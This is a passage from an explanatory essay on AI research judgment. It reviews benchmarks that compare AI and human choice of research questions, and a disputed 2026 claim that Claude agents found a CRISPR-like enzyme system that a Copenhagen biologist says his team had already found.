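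A review of 540 of the models' final submissions found no component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, which suggests that these tasks reward carefully combining known methods more than inventing new ones.

### Could a machine disagree with people and be right?

A machine that chose better questions than people do would score badly on any test of agreement with them. Trehan and Chopra accept that the alternatives in their pairs could be the better directions. A program could also score well without any judgment. The authors' option was closer in meaning to the description of the paper in 64 of the 80 pairs, so always picking the closer option would have produced 80 per cent agreement, more than any model achieved.

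IdeaTaste gives a more direct reason for doubt. Llama 4 Scout matched the most published ideas, but human reviewers rated its proposals lowest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, yet the reviewers scored its proposals above the published papers for soundness, presentation and contribution. An older precedent is AM's focus on a kind of number that Lenat thought unimportant but Ramanujan had already studied.

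Zhong and colleagues tested the objection that the agents were spotting good ideas researchers had missed. Eleven reviewers read 192 documents without knowing which came from people. If the objection were right, the proposals that matched no published paper should have done well, but they did worst. On a 100-point scale for expected success, matched proposals scored 15 points below the papers they matched, and unmatched proposals scored 26 points below unmatched papers.

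This makes it unlikely that the typical unusual proposal is an overlooked outstanding idea, but a few could be. The reviewers read only 48 unmatched proposals. If one in a hundred were outstanding, a sample of that size would contain none about 62 per cent of the time. The reviewers were also predicting success, which is itself a test of human taste. They labelled 86 per cent of the AI's proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39 per cent of the papers, and this may have affected their scores.

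Better evidence would come from the results of the choice. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 502 points where an agent's work could have gone in two directions and records showed which turned out better. They gave other models the work up to that point and asked them to choose. Each pair of options was presented in both orders, and a model had to choose correctly both times, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7 per cent.

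Across 14 models, accuracy averaged 62.3 per cent when a decisive fact was already visible and 21.0 per cent when only substantial further work would reveal the answer. Longer reasoning did not help. The objection does not apply to these scores, because they do not rely on anyone's preferences. But people had set the tasks, and success meant passing tests or improving a research score, so the results do not show whether a task was worth doing.

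To find out whether machines choose better questions than people, researchers would have to investigate questions chosen by each. They could mix the questions, assign them at random to equally capable teams with equal budgets, and later check which answers other scientists used. Kanke suggests a small version, in which agents and people each divide the same budget among experiments. Chenglei Si and colleagues have already run a similar test with research ideas. Experts rated a language model's ideas as more novel than people's, but the advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out.

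Even that experiment would need some agreement on what makes an answer valuable. Counting how often an answer is later used would favour questions in busy fields. Rittel and Webber saw a similar difficulty in public policy, where people with different values disagree about what the problem is.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026, a machine briefly seemed to have found something in a biological search that people had missed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, as a strange pattern of repeated DNA, and scientists later turned it into a tool for editing genes.

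Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a large database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked 3,500 for closer study and narrowed them to 20. One agent then noticed a long series of repeats next to an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. It counted the repeats, measured their spacing, searched the literature for earlier descriptions and reported the find to the scientists, who did all the laboratory work.

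The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic claimed that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and an extra protein as parts of a larger system. The company's scientists found that the virus makes short pieces of RNA from the repeats, but they did not find out what the system does.

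Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that a patent filing from 2023 includes them. He and his colleagues had found the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement but had not published them. Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper while using it for his research.

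He sees two possible explanations. Information about his work may have reached the model through training, or people may have guided the search more than Anthropic's description suggests. He finds the second more plausible and told CNN he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them, which answers only the first explanation.

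Neither side's account fully settles how much direction the agents had. The scientists chose the kind of enzyme and gave the agents five examples of it, but did not publish their exact prompts. Mestre doubts that agents could have found the system so quickly without more help, since it is rare and its repeats are hard to tell from random DNA. He was also struck that Claude had used data from the same 2022 experiment that his own team had analysed, though he accepts that this could be a coincidence because people in the field work in similar ways. The prompts and the agents' records would probably settle the question.

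Outside scientists disagree about what the search shows about Claude's judgment. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that the agents had a broad instruction and had to decide for themselves what was interesting, which he called a real shift. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin thought AI was better at finding a needle in a haystack than at imaginative breakthroughs, and pointed out that four of the report's six authors were senior molecular biologists and experts in the field.

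The agents did not choose to study reverse transcriptases, but if Anthropic's account is accurate, one of them picked out something that a specialist had considered worth years of study. That is respectable judgment, although the agent had a famous precedent, since CRISPR first attracted attention because of repeats beside a gene. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the scientists supplied more of that judgment.

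### Who chose the questions and who judged them

People set the research area in every case. Within that area, Fujimura's agents chose their own questions, Kanke's chose experiments, and Claude chose which of many enzymes deserved attention. In TasteVal, the problem was fixed before the model started.

Fujimura listed the qualities of a good question and left the agent to score them. IdeaTaste defined success as resemblance to what researchers later published. Anthropic's scientists asked for "interesting" examples and said the agents had to decide what "interesting" meant.

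Fujimura could have refused permission, but the agents never asked for it. Another AI agent restarted the work after interruptions and relayed the reviews. A badly chosen question wasted some computing but did no other harm.

AI models checked Fujimura's papers and Kanke's experiments, while people reviewed a sample of the proposals in IdeaTaste. Anthropic's scientists examined the enzyme system in the laboratory. Claude had searched the literature to check that the system was new, but its search did not include Mestre's work.
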